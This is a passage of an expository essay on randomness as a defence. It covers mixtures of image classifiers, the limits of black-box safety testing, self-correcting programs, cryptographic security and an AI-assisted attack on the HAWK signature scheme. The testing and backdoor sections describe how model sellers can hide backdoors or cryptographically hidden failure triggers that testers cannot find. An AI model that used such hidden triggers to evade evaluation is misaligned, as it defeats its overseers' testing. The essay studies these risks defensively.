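Even by Yudkowsky's standard, randomness is justified for a public chatbot or an email assistant, because some of the people choosing the inputs are hostile.

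### Mixtures of image classifiers

Machine learning researchers have tried to play Yao's game with image classifiers. A change to a picture that is too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial training* is the standard defense. It searches for the most damaging small change to each training picture, trains the network to classify the changed pictures correctly, and repeats. In symbols, it tries to find the network f that minimizes

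average over pictures x of (max over small changes d of the loss of f on x + d).

This combines the two kinds of guarantee. An attacker picks the change to the picture, but the picture itself comes from a distribution, so even a perfect solution could leave some pictures on which the attacker always succeeds.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) analyzed this as a game between a classifier and an attacker who incurs a small penalty for each change. They proved that the game has no stable outcome if neither side randomizes, because whenever the classifier adapts to an attack, a different attack becomes the best one. They also proved that a mixture of two classifiers can outperform any fixed classifier. The second classifier is the best response to attacks on the first, so a change that fools one tends not to fool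 the other. This resembles algorithms A and B.

They then built such a mixture for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. It used an adversarially trained network for 80% of its answers and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, for the other 20%. Under attack, the mixture was right 55% of the time, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested the method with a stronger attack, and the mixture did worse than the single network in every comparison they made. The earlier attack had targeted the average of the two networks, and it could miss changes that fool one of them.

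*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives the exact condition under which mixing two networks helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of pictures on which an attacker can fool each network. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either network but no single change fools both. Mixing helps if and only if P is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mixture then chooses between the networks with a fair coin, and its failure rate is (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. For example, if an attacker can fool each network on half of the pictures and P is 20%, the coin lowers the failure rate from 50% to 40%. In the 2020 method, an attacker could fool the second network on every picture, so the difference was large and the condition was very hard to meet. An uneven split such as 80/20 never beats both the fair coin and the stronger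 network alone.

If an attacker can fool each of M networks on a share η of the pictures, a mixture that picks one of them at random has a failure rate of at least η/M. For four networks at 51%, this minimum is about 13%. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four networks to complement one another, accuracy under attack rose from 48.7% for one network to 52.1% for the mixture, which is still a failure rate of about 48%. Changes that fool one network usually fool the others too, so mixing them helps little. Voting among language models likewise helps less when they make the same errors.

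Whether randomness is needed at all depends on the number of categories. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that when there are only two, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as any given randomized one. An averaging argument explains why. Suppose the randomized classifier answers "cat" with probability q(x) and "dog" otherwise. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, a deterministic classifier can answer "cat" whenever q(x) is above t. If an attacker can raise q(x) on a picture of a dog to at most 30%, then 30% of the thresholds give a classifier that the attacker can fool on that picture, and the same holds for cats in reverse. Averaged over all thresholds, the failure rate equals that of the randomized classifier, so at least one threshold does no worse. (The argument assumes that changes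 cost the attacker nothing. The attacker in Pinot and colleagues' theorem pays for them, so the two results don't conflict.)

This fails with three categories. Suppose an attacker can turn any two of three pictures, of a cat, a dog and a fox, into the same blurry picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give one label to each of the three possible blurry pictures, so the attacker can always fool it on at least two of the three animals. A classifier that flips a fair coin between the two possible labels each time fails on each animal half of the time, so its failure rate is 1/2 instead of 2/3. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, used graph theory to study such cases and found that randomizing can significantly lower the best achievable failure rate.

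Several premises of Yao's principle don't hold for trained networks. The principle assumes finite lists that both players can search completely. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures, and the usual theory treats the set as infinite. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved that the order of play still makes no difference if both sides may randomize, so mixtures arbitrarily close to the best possible one exist. They also proposed algorithms for learning such a mixture. But this training requires the attacker's best response to the current mixture, and real attack programs find good responses that are not necessarily the best. A mixture that withstands one program may therefore fail against a better one, as the 2020 mixture did.

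The mixture must also draw a new network for each picture, independently of the picture and without the attacker seeing the draw. If a manufacturer picks one network at random and uses it in all its cameras, the classifier is deterministic, and an attacker can buy a camera and study it. Even with a new draw for each picture, the failure rates are far too high to withstand an attacker who can retry.

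### What testing can find

The averaging half of Yao's principle also limits what testers can learn about a model. Here the tester is the algorithm and the model is its input. Suppose a faulty model fails on a set of prompts chosen uniformly at random, which makes up a fraction ε of all possible prompts, and answers every other prompt exactly as a safe model would. The tester may send m prompts, choosing each one after seeing the answers to the earlier ones.

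A deterministic tester always sends the same first prompt, and as long as the answers look safe, its rules determine each next prompt, so the m prompts it sends form a fixed list. Each prompt on the list is a failing prompt with probability ε, so by the union bound the list contains a failing prompt with probability at most mε. The faulty model therefore passes all the tests with probability at least 1 − mε. By averaging, for every randomized tester there is some particular set of failing prompts that the tester misses with probability at least 1 − mε.

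Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a version of this result in which a random polynomial, used as a hash function, determines which prompts fail. If one prompt in a million fails, the model passes all 100,000 tests with probability at least 90%, however the tester chooses them. If a fraction ε of prompts fail, a tester who picks prompts at random needs about 3/ε of them for a 95% chance of finding a failure, by the rule of three.

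If failing prompts are scattered at random and make up a share ε of the test distribution, ordinary users will also meet them at a rate of only about ε. Srivastava points out that such failures are hard to find but add little to the average risk. The tester's estimate can be much further off if failing inputs are rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that was tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Suppose that failing inputs make up a share δ of the inputs in use, and that L is the difference in average harm between failing and normal inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tester draws m samples from the test distribution, any estimate of the risk in use has an average error of at least (δL/4)(1−ε)^m, either for the faulty model or for a safe one that looks the same. With 100 samples, an ε of 0.1%, and both δ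 and L equal to 1, the error is at least 22.6 percentage points. Someone who uses cryptography to hide the trigger for a failure can make it common in use and practically impossible for testers to find.

These bounds describe the worst possible model. The failures of trained models have patterns that a tester can follow, unlike failures scattered at random. For example, if one wording of a harmful request fails more often than another, a tester can use that to choose what to try next. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive testers can gain on particular kinds of model. The limit of mε also applies to an attacker who can only send prompts and read the answers. If a model's failures had no pattern and affected only one prompt in 2^128, neither testers nor attackers could expect to find a failure by sending prompts.

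## Turning "right on most inputs" into "right on every input"

Yao's principle requires good results on every distribution. For some functions, good results on one distribution are enough, and the conversion takes a few lines of code.

### Correcting a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs

Suppose a program P should compute f(x) = 7x modulo 101. It is right for every x from 0 to 100 except x = 10, where it returns 0 instead of 70. Rerunning P on 10 gives 0 again.

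A second program can use P to compute the right answer for 10. It picks r uniformly at random from 0 to 100 and outputs P(10 + r) − P(r), doing all arithmetic modulo 101. If r is 33, P(43) is 99 and P(33) is 29, and the difference is 70. This works because 7(x + r) − 7r equals 7x for every r. The output is wrong only if one of the two calls is made on the bad input, which happens when r is 0 or 10, about 2% of the time.

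The same trick works for every x and every linear function modulo a prime. If r is uniformly random, so is x + r, because adding x only reorders the possible values. If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two calls is wrong with probability 1%, so by the union bound the output is wrong with probability at most 2%, whatever x is. This holds even if an adversary chose the bad inputs, as long as they did so before r was drawn.

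An error rate of at most 1% over random inputs has become an error probability of at most 2% on every input, so voting now helps. By the earlier bound for majority votes, 70 rounds, or 140 runs of P, reduce the chance of error below 2^−128. Voting over repeated runs of P(10) would achieve nothing, because P behaves like the blind-spot model, but the random shift makes it behave like the coin-flip model. As with Freivalds' check, the random choices must stay secret.

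Theorists call this a *random self-reduction*, and a program that uses it to repair another program is a *self-corrector*. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, trace random self-reductions to a 1984 paper on encryption by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced self-correctors around 1990, and Richard Lipton did so independently.

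The corrector is useful only if it does less work than computing f directly. Here it adds and subtracts, while P multiplies. Its user must also know that P is right on most inputs, so Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld paired each corrector with a *self-tester*. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarizes how the two fit together. For linear functions, the tester picks random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y). A program that almost always passes agrees with some linear function on almost all inputs. That function might be 8x instead of 7x, so the tester must also compare the corrected value at x = 1 with the known answer, 7.

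### Random questions with related answers

Erata and colleagues give a general definition with two conditions. First, each input on which the corrector runs P must be uniformly random over the whole domain, whatever x is, though the inputs may depend on one another, as x + r and r do. Second, there must be a formula that recovers f(x) from x, the coins and the correct answers on those inputs. If the corrector makes k calls and P is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the output is wrong with probability at most kε.

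The first condition is easy to get wrong. In the MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) introduced the idea with a buggy calculator and the sum 595 + 1431. The user picks a random r, adds 595 + r to 1431 − r, repeats this many times and takes the most common result. Each number looks random on its own, but the two always sum to 2026. If the bug affects exactly the pairs with that sum, every round fails, even though only one pair in n has that sum in arithmetic modulo n. The procedure works when bugs are scattered, but it does not work when an adversary chooses where to put them.

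Lipton's corrector works for any polynomial of low degree. For a quadratic f, the identity

f(x) = 3f(x + b) − 3f(x + 2b) + f(x + 3b)

holds for every b. If b is uniformly random modulo a prime larger than 3, so is each of the three inputs on the right. In general, a polynomial of degree d in many variables becomes a degree-d polynomial in one variable, t, along the line x + tb. Its values at t = 1, …, d + 1 determine the whole curve, including f(x) at t = 0. If P is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all d + 1 calls are right with probability at least 2/3.

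His best-known example is the *permanent* of a matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, it is the sum of the products given by every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. The fastest known methods take exponentially many steps in n, but the permanent is a polynomial of degree n in the entries. So a program that is wrong on 1 in 63 of the 20 × 20 matrices modulo a suitable prime can be used to compute the permanent of any such matrix, by calling it 21 times per round and taking a vote across rounds. If no fast program can compute the permanent of every matrix, then no fast program can compute it for nearly all matrices either. As *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* points out, every self-correctable function that is hard in the worst case is also hard on average.

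Researchers are still lowering the accuracy that P needs. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) computes each entry of a matrix product by collecting many candidate values and taking the most common one. This works if the correct value comes up slightly more often than it would by random guessing. *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (2026) starts from a program that is right on only a small fraction of inputs.

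Neural networks can learn functions of this kind. In a *group word problem*, the input is a sequence g₁, …, gₙ of elements of a finite group, such as rotations of a solid, and the answer is their product in order. The sequence can be hidden by drawing random elements r₁, …, rₙ and replacing g₁ by g₁r₁, g₂ by r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, and so on. The new sequence is uniformly random, and its product is the old one times rₙ, so a single call is enough, and multiplying the result by rₙ⁻¹ gives the answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on such problems. The networks solved every length tested, up to 128, when they could write out the running product, and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. A trained network that was right on 99% of random sequences could be corrected to be right on every sequence, with no knowledge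 of how it works inside.

### The barrier for NP-complete problems

Many practical problems, such as scheduling and routing, have no obvious algebraic structure. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Satisfiability, for example, asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true, and an assignment that does so is the proof. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means a fast program for it would yield fast programs for everything in NP. Nobody knows of short proofs for all of its "no" answers.

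Bogdanov and Trevisan proved in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2005) that if any NP-complete problem has a self-corrector of a common type, then its "no" answers also have short checkable proofs, given some fixed advice for each input length. This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of classes of problems in which each class contains the one before, to its third level. Most theorists consider that unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

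Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow had already proved this in 1993 for random self-reductions. Suppose a checker wants to know that a formula x is unsatisfiable, and a prover can solve any formula but may lie. The checker runs the reduction 10,000 times with fresh coins. If each run needs 10 calls, the checker sends the prover 100,000 random formulas. The prover has to attach a satisfying assignment to each "yes", so it can only lie by answering a false "no". Suppose the checker is also told, as advice, that half of all formulas of this length are satisfiable. It then expects about 50,000 "yes" answers, give or take 500, and rejects if the number is more than 1,500 short. A lying prover can hide at most about 3,000 satisfiable formulas without being rejected. This spoils at most about 3,000 of the 10,000 runs, so most runs still give the right answer for x.

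The checker can predict the number of "yes" answers only because the distribution of the formulas doesn't depend on x. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the argument to correctors whose calls do depend on x. Their theorem still assumes that the corrector chooses all its calls before seeing any answers, that it works with every program that is right on most inputs, and that a fast program can generate inputs from the distribution. Holenstein and Künzler (2018), in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, describe the case of correctors that choose later calls based on earlier answers as an important open question. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the code of P. The known reductions for lattice problems, on which some modern encryption rests, don't contradict it, since they start from problems that are unlikely to be NP-complete. Ilango and Lombardi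 propose another way around such barriers that scrambles programs and needs assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP.

Satisfiability has no known way to spread one formula over all formulas while keeping the answer recoverable. Difficulty doesn't explain this, since the permanent is at least as hard and does have a comparable method. Renaming the variables gives up to n! formulas with the same answer, but these are a tiny share of all formulas, and P could be wrong on all of them. *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers* (2025) studies a weaker goal in which the wrong answers fall on a randomly chosen set of inputs. Equivalent formulas are much more useful there, because random errors are unlikely to hit most of them.

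### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that whoever trained a model can trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, but the seller has built in a list of people whose filings always pass, or a secret way of rewriting an address that makes any filing pass. Goldwasser and different co-authors showed in 2022 that a seller can hide some backdoors so well that finding them would require breaking standard cryptography. The 2024 paper uses self-correction to remove backdoors without looking for them.

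The first difficulty is that these models take real numbers as inputs. Erata and colleagues wrote software that found suitable formulas for 64 of 80 functions, including the sigmoid, a curve that many neural networks use. The sigmoid's value at x follows from its values at x + r and r. But on a bounded set of real numbers, x + r isn't uniformly random. Its distribution depends on x, and it may lie outside the set on which the model is accurate.

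Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick a random point in the set, draw a line through it and the input x*, and pick a second point on that line so that each point on its own is uniformly random in the set. They fit a straight line to the model's answers at the two points, extend it to x*, repeat this, and take the median. The second point can't be uniform along the line. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius, so both points are usually near the surface and close together. Extending the line back to x* therefore magnifies small errors in the model's answers.

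| True relationship | What the model must already achieve | What the method guarantees for every input |
|---|---|---|
| Close to linear in n variables | Error at most δ/(20n) on most inputs | Error at most δ from the linear function |
| Close to a polynomial of degree d | Error smaller than δ by a factor of about (nd²)^d, on all but a fraction 1/(20d) of inputs | Error at most δ from the polynomial |
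| Close to a "Fourier-heavy" yes-or-no function, such as a shallow decision tree | Wrong on a very small share of inputs | A new model whose distribution hardly depends on the seller's model |

The guarantees fail only with a tiny probability over the defender's random choices. For linear functions, the number of calls doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labeled data. Learning the function would take at least about n examples. A second version of the linear method uses some labeled data to magnify errors less and to stop an attacker from pushing the average answer in one direction.

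The requirements are strict. With 100 variables, the seller's model must be accurate to δ/2,000. For decision trees of depth 5, the paper's conditions require a model that is wrong on at most about one input in 37,000. Some of the loss of accuracy for polynomials is also unavoidable. In a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the function 1 − (x₁² + x₂² + …) is below 0.01 on all but about one part in 10^22 of the volume, but it equals 1 at the center. A model that always outputs 0 is nearly perfect on average, and its answers can't be used to determine whether the right value at the center is 0 or 1.

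The defender can measure the model's accuracy on a random sample, but has to assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed and that the truth is close to one of these kinds of function. If the truth differs from the linear function at x*, the corrected answer will be wrong because it will still be the linear one, but the seller won't have chosen it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the defender needs some assumption of this kind. If the true labels have no structure, the defender can learn nothing about the correct label at x* from a model's answers on other inputs, and might as well train a new model.

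### Random paraphrases

In April 2026, Vafa, one of the paper's authors, listed as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful sense". The obvious candidate for a random shift is a paraphrase. A program would reword a prompt at random many times, send each version to the model and take the majority answer.

This would give a per-input guarantee if paraphrases met the two conditions in Erata and colleagues' definition. They fail the first, which requires each paraphrase to be distributed like a typical prompt, whatever the original was. A paraphrase of a question about a rare disease is still a question about that disease. Unlike x + r modulo a prime, which reveals nothing about x, a paraphrase reveals nearly everything about the prompt. A model that is wrong about the disease may therefore be wrong on every wording, with little effect on its average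 accuracy.

In the tax example, rewriting every address in a standard format would disable the secret spelling but not the list of favored people, because the rewritten filing has to keep the person's name.

A weaker condition would be enough for some prompts. Suppose the paraphrasing program is at most M times as likely to produce any given paraphrase of x as an ordinary user is to send it. If the model fails on a fraction ε of ordinary prompts, it fails on each paraphrase with probability at most Mε. (Bogdanov and Trevisan call reductions with a similar property *smooth*.) For a topic that makes up one prompt in 1,000, and a program that rewords questions just as people ask them, M is 1,000. With an ε of 1 in 100,000, each paraphrase fails at most 1% of the time and voting works. For a topic that makes up one prompt in a million, the bound is 1,000%, which is too high to be useful. An attacker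 can make M large by choosing a rare topic, or by writing in a style that the program preserves and ordinary users never use.

The second condition is that the right answers to the paraphrases determine the right answer to the original. With P(x + r) − P(r), algebra ensures this. With language, a small change in wording can alter the correct answer. "Can my landlord enter without notice?" and "Can my landlord enter without permission?" look like paraphrases, but in many places the answers differ. A request for a poem has no single right answer, so there is nothing to vote on except perhaps whether to comply. The paraphrasing program is usually also a language model with its own failures, and it takes the attacker's text as input.

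| Original question | Questions used instead | Distribution independent of the original? | Original answer recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7x modulo 101 | x + r and r | Yes | Yes, by subtraction |
| Permanent of a matrix | Matrices on a random line | Yes | Yes, by interpolation |
| Is this formula satisfiable? | The same formula with renamed variables | No | Yes, the answer is the same |
| A user's prompt | Random paraphrases | No | Often |
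| A user's prompt | Unrelated random prompts | Yes | No |

For language, the two conditions conflict. The more freely a program rewords a prompt, the more the result resembles a typical prompt, but the less useful its answer is for answering the original. A light rewording preserves the answer but stays close to the original, where an attacker may have found or planted a whole region of failures. In the measurements on harmful requests, the failure rates of different wordings often differed by orders of magnitude, so rewording can move a prompt into or out of some of these regions. But an average over rewordings does not bound the failure rate on every prompt, and no known theorem about language gives such a bound.

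## Cryptographic guarantees and the unproven assumptions beneath them

Someone who attacks encryption software can choose the inputs, retry billions of times and study the complete design, so the only secret is a random key. Cryptographers still offer a guarantee against every attacker with limited computing power, whatever the method of attack. The guarantee depends on unproven claims that certain mathematical problems are hard, and several such claims fared badly in 2026.

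### Security as a game

Cryptographers define security through a game between an attacker and a program that holds the key. In the standard game for encryption, the program picks the key at random. The attacker may send it any messages and see their encryptions. Then the attacker submits two messages of equal length, and the program flips a fair coin to decide which one to encrypt. The attacker sees the result, may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses which message was encrypted.

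Blind guessing wins half the time, so only the excess over 1/2 counts as success. The scheme is secure if, for a negligible δ,

for every efficient attacker, Pr over the key and other coins [the attacker guesses right] ≤ 1/2 + δ.

These rules give the attacker a lot of power. A scheme that leaked only the first letter of each message would fail, because the attacker could submit two messages with different first letters. A scheme that always encrypted a given message the same way would also fail, because the attacker could ask for encryptions of both messages beforehand and compare. Secure encryption therefore needs fresh random bits for every message as well as a random key. For digital signatures, which show who wrote a message, the attacker may ask for signatures on any messages and wins by producing a valid signature on a new one.

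The definition is a per-input guarantee with attackers in place of inputs. In the table of inputs and coins, each attacker becomes a row and each key a column, and no efficient attacker may win on noticeably more than half of the columns. The attacker is adaptive and sees many outputs that depend on the same key. Alon, Matias and Szegedy's signed counters failed against such an adversary, but here the limit on the attacker's computing time is supposed to protect the key.

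In theory, "efficient" means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n, and "negligible" means that δ eventually falls below 1/n^c for every c. These definitions describe what happens as keys get longer, so they don't give a specific bound on running time or δ for any particular key length.

Engineers instead measure security in bits. A scheme has *128-bit security* if the best known attack takes about as much work as trying 2^128 keys, or 3.4 × 10^38. Someone who tests a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and would have about a one in 11 trillion chance of finding the right one in the first year. The key itself may be much longer than 128 bits. A 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, gives only about 112 bits of security, because factoring the key is far quicker than trying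 every possible one.

A probability of 2^−128 can be a proved bound or an estimate. It is a proved bound on the chance that a composite number passes 64 rounds of the Miller-Rabin test. For encryption, it is an estimate based on the best published attack, and a better attack would change it.

### A cipher that needs no assumption

The *one-time pad* meets the definition even if the word "efficient" is removed. Its key is as many random bits as the message has, and the sender flips each message bit whose key bit is 1. For any message and any encrypted text of the same length, exactly one key turns the message into that text. Every encrypted text is therefore equally likely, whatever the message was, and even an attacker with unlimited computing power guesses right exactly half the time. A self-corrector uses the same fact when it replaces x with x + r.

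The one-time pad doesn't stop an attacker from altering a message in transit, but there is an unconditional defense against that too. The sender and receiver share two random numbers a and b below a large prime p, and the sender attaches the tag am + b modulo p to the message m. To someone who has seen one message and its tag, all p values of a are still equally likely. For any other message and tag, exactly one of those values fits, so a forgery succeeds with probability 1/p. Wegman and Carter developed tags of this kind from their universal hash functions in 1981.

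The drawback is that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, as Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s. If the sender uses a pad twice, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted texts to cancel out the key, leaving the difference between the two messages. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had issued duplicate pads.

If the key is short, an attacker with unlimited time wins the game. Suppose a 128-bit key encrypts a million-bit message. At most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible messages could have produced a given encrypted text, one for each key. By trying every key, the attacker can almost always rule out one of the two messages in the game. A guarantee for short keys can therefore cover only attackers with limited time, and it requires a reason to believe that they have no shortcut. Nobody has proved the absence of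 a shortcut for any cipher whose key is much shorter than the messages it protects.

### Proofs that use the attacker

Cryptographers prove that anyone who could break their scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. Such a proof, called a *security reduction*, describes a program that solves the hard problem by running the attacker as a subroutine.

A simple case uses a *pseudo-random generator*, a function G that stretches a short random key into a long string. The sender encrypts as with the one-time pad, but uses G's output as the pad. The hardness assumption is that no efficient program can tell G's output from truly random bits.

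Suppose an attacker chooses two messages, sees one of them encrypted, and guesses which one it was with probability 1/2 + ε of being right. A program can use this attacker to distinguish G's output from random strings. It receives a string s, lets the attacker choose two messages, flips a coin to pick one, and encrypts it with s as the pad. It answers "generator" if the attacker guesses right and "random" otherwise. When s is truly random, the cipher is a one-time pad, so the attacker is right exactly half of the time. When s comes from G, the attacker is right with probability 1/2 + ε, so the program answers "generator" more often by a margin of ε. If no efficient program can achieve a margin above δ, no efficient attacker can have an ε above δ.

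The program never looks inside the attacker, so the proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. (A self-corrector treats a faulty program in the same way.)

Some reductions weaken the guarantee. Many proofs for schemes that encrypt q messages give only ε ≤ qδ, so with 2^40 messages, a δ of 2^−128 becomes a bound of 2^−88. A reduction also covers only what the game allows the attacker to do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions that the company's model had earlier found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries. These were all programmers' errors, which a theorem about the algorithm can't rule out. The proof may also be wrong. Computers can now check many mathematical proofs, but the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) describe the tools for checking game-based proofs as still evolving.

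### Why P ≠ NP is not enough

The security of every cipher with short keys depends on P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast solution method. Given some messages and their encryptions, anyone can quickly check whether a proposed key fits. If P = NP, a fast program for satisfiability would exist and could be used to find the key.

P ≠ NP is a statement about worst cases. It means that every fast program for satisfiability fails on some formulas, but those formulas could be so rare that nobody ever encounters one. Cipher keys are chosen at random, so a cipher needs a problem that is hard for nearly all random choices. It also needs a way to generate a hard problem together with its solution, because the rightful owner has to know the key.

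A *one-way function* f is easy to compute, but any efficient program that receives f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudo-random generator, and so into a cipher with short keys. Conversely, any such cipher yields a one-way function.

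In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what mathematicians have proved. He illustrated them with the story of a teacher who wants to embarrass the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve.

| World | What is true there | What cryptography is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as strong | Methods like the one-time pad |
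| Heuristica | Hard inputs exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | Methods like the one-time pad |
| Pessiland | Hard inputs are easy to find, but not together with their solutions | Methods like the one-time pad |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Signatures, and encryption between people who already share a key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Also encryption between strangers, as on the web |

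In Pessiland, it is easy to generate problems that are hard to solve, but not to generate them together with their solutions. Internet security assumes that we live in Cryptomania, where public-key cryptography is possible. A proof of P ≠ NP would essentially rule out only Algorithmica, the world where P = NP, so it wouldn't establish that any cipher is secure.

P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity). He believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, so their existence is also unproven. Fortnow points out that the formal answer and the practical one could differ. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, in which case today's ciphers would still be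 safe in practice. Or P ≠ NP could be true while programs solve every instance that people care about.

### Lattice problems and their worst cases

Since nobody knows how to build encryption on P ≠ NP alone, public-key schemes rely on a few specific problems. RSA, invented in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring a number N that is the product of two large primes. To encrypt m, the sender computes c = m^e modulo N, where e is public. For a fixed N, RSA has a random self-reduction: an attacker without the secret key can pick a random r, try to decrypt c·r^e, and divide the result by r to get m. The number c·r^e looks uniformly random, whatever c is. An attacker with a program that decrypts only 1% of the ciphertexts for a given N can therefore decrypt any of them in about 100 tries.

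Under one RSA key, either nearly all messages are hard to read or none are. This guarantee doesn't extend across keys, since some values of N could be much easier to factor than others.

For lattice problems, the difficulty is also spread across the keys. A *lattice* is the set of points you can reach from the origin by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors, like the crossings of a slanted grid in hundreds of dimensions. The best known methods for finding the shortest step between two different lattice points take time exponential in the dimension.

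In 1996 Miklós Ajtai studied the problem of taking random vectors with entries modulo q and finding small integers, not all zero, that give the vectors a weighted sum of zero modulo q. He proved that any program with a reasonable chance of solving this problem can also be used to find fairly short vectors in every lattice of a related dimension. His reduction turns any given lattice into a random instance of the problem by scattering random points so widely that their positions relative to the lattice are almost uniform. The program's solution then gives a way to combine these points into a shorter lattice vector, and the reduction can repeat the process with that vector.

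In 2005, Oded Regev introduced *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem behind much of today's lattice encryption. An attacker must find a secret list s of n numbers modulo q, given many random lists a, each with its dot product with s modulo q, plus a small random error. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would find s from about n equations. But each elimination step combines the errors, which soon grow too large for the method to work. Regev proved that a program that solves random instances of LWE yields a quantum algorithm that finds fairly short vectors in every lattice of dimension n.

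Part of his proof uses the shift x + r again. Adding the product of a and a random list t to each equation changes the secret from s to s + t, which is uniformly random, so no secret can be much harder or easier to find than the others.

The reductions in these theorems are too loose to give a useful security bound for keys of practical size, so designers choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need. Most deployed schemes also replace the random lists with structured ones, in which a single list of 256 numbers generates a whole block of 256 lists. This makes public keys much smaller. At its lowest security level, FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, has public keys of about 9,600 bytes, compared with 800 bytes for its structured counterpart ML-KEM. But the worst-case guarantee then depends on the hardness of problems on lattices with the same structure,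 known as *module lattices*, and these problems might be easier.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardized ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both are *post-quantum* schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA by factoring numbers quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

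### HAWK and RSA-896

HAWK was a candidate for another post-quantum signature standard. The secret key is a convenient description of a lattice, and the public key is a scrambled description of the same lattice. In July 2026, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, Anthropic published an attack on it. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack with one researcher in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

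The attack uses a symmetry, meaning a way to map the lattice onto itself. Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that anyone who found such a symmetry could work out the secret key, but nobody had settled whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattices. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, showed that recovering the key reduces to finding shortest vectors in about half the original dimension.

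| Version | Estimated cost of finding the key before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The researchers recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version for testing attacks, in a few hours on a single server. For HAWK-512, the new attack takes about four trillion times less computation than the old one but is still far from feasible. But NIST asks that attacks on its lowest security level take about as much computation as breaking AES-128, or about 2^143 logic operations, and HAWK-512 no longer meets that requirement. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on July 29. Doubling the key size would restore its strength, but small keys had been its main advantage.

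Forging HAWK signatures is still as hard as solving the scheme's lattice problem, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude wrote and the cryptographer Matthew Green posted on his blog. The attack left this security reduction intact but showed that the lattice problem is easier than the designers had estimated. It depends on the number system they chose. It doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme, and Straznickas and Weis list number systems that would have avoided it. Green himself was most concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics (Cryptography Engineering). Van Gent agreed that only one modest step had been missing (Leiden University, 2026).

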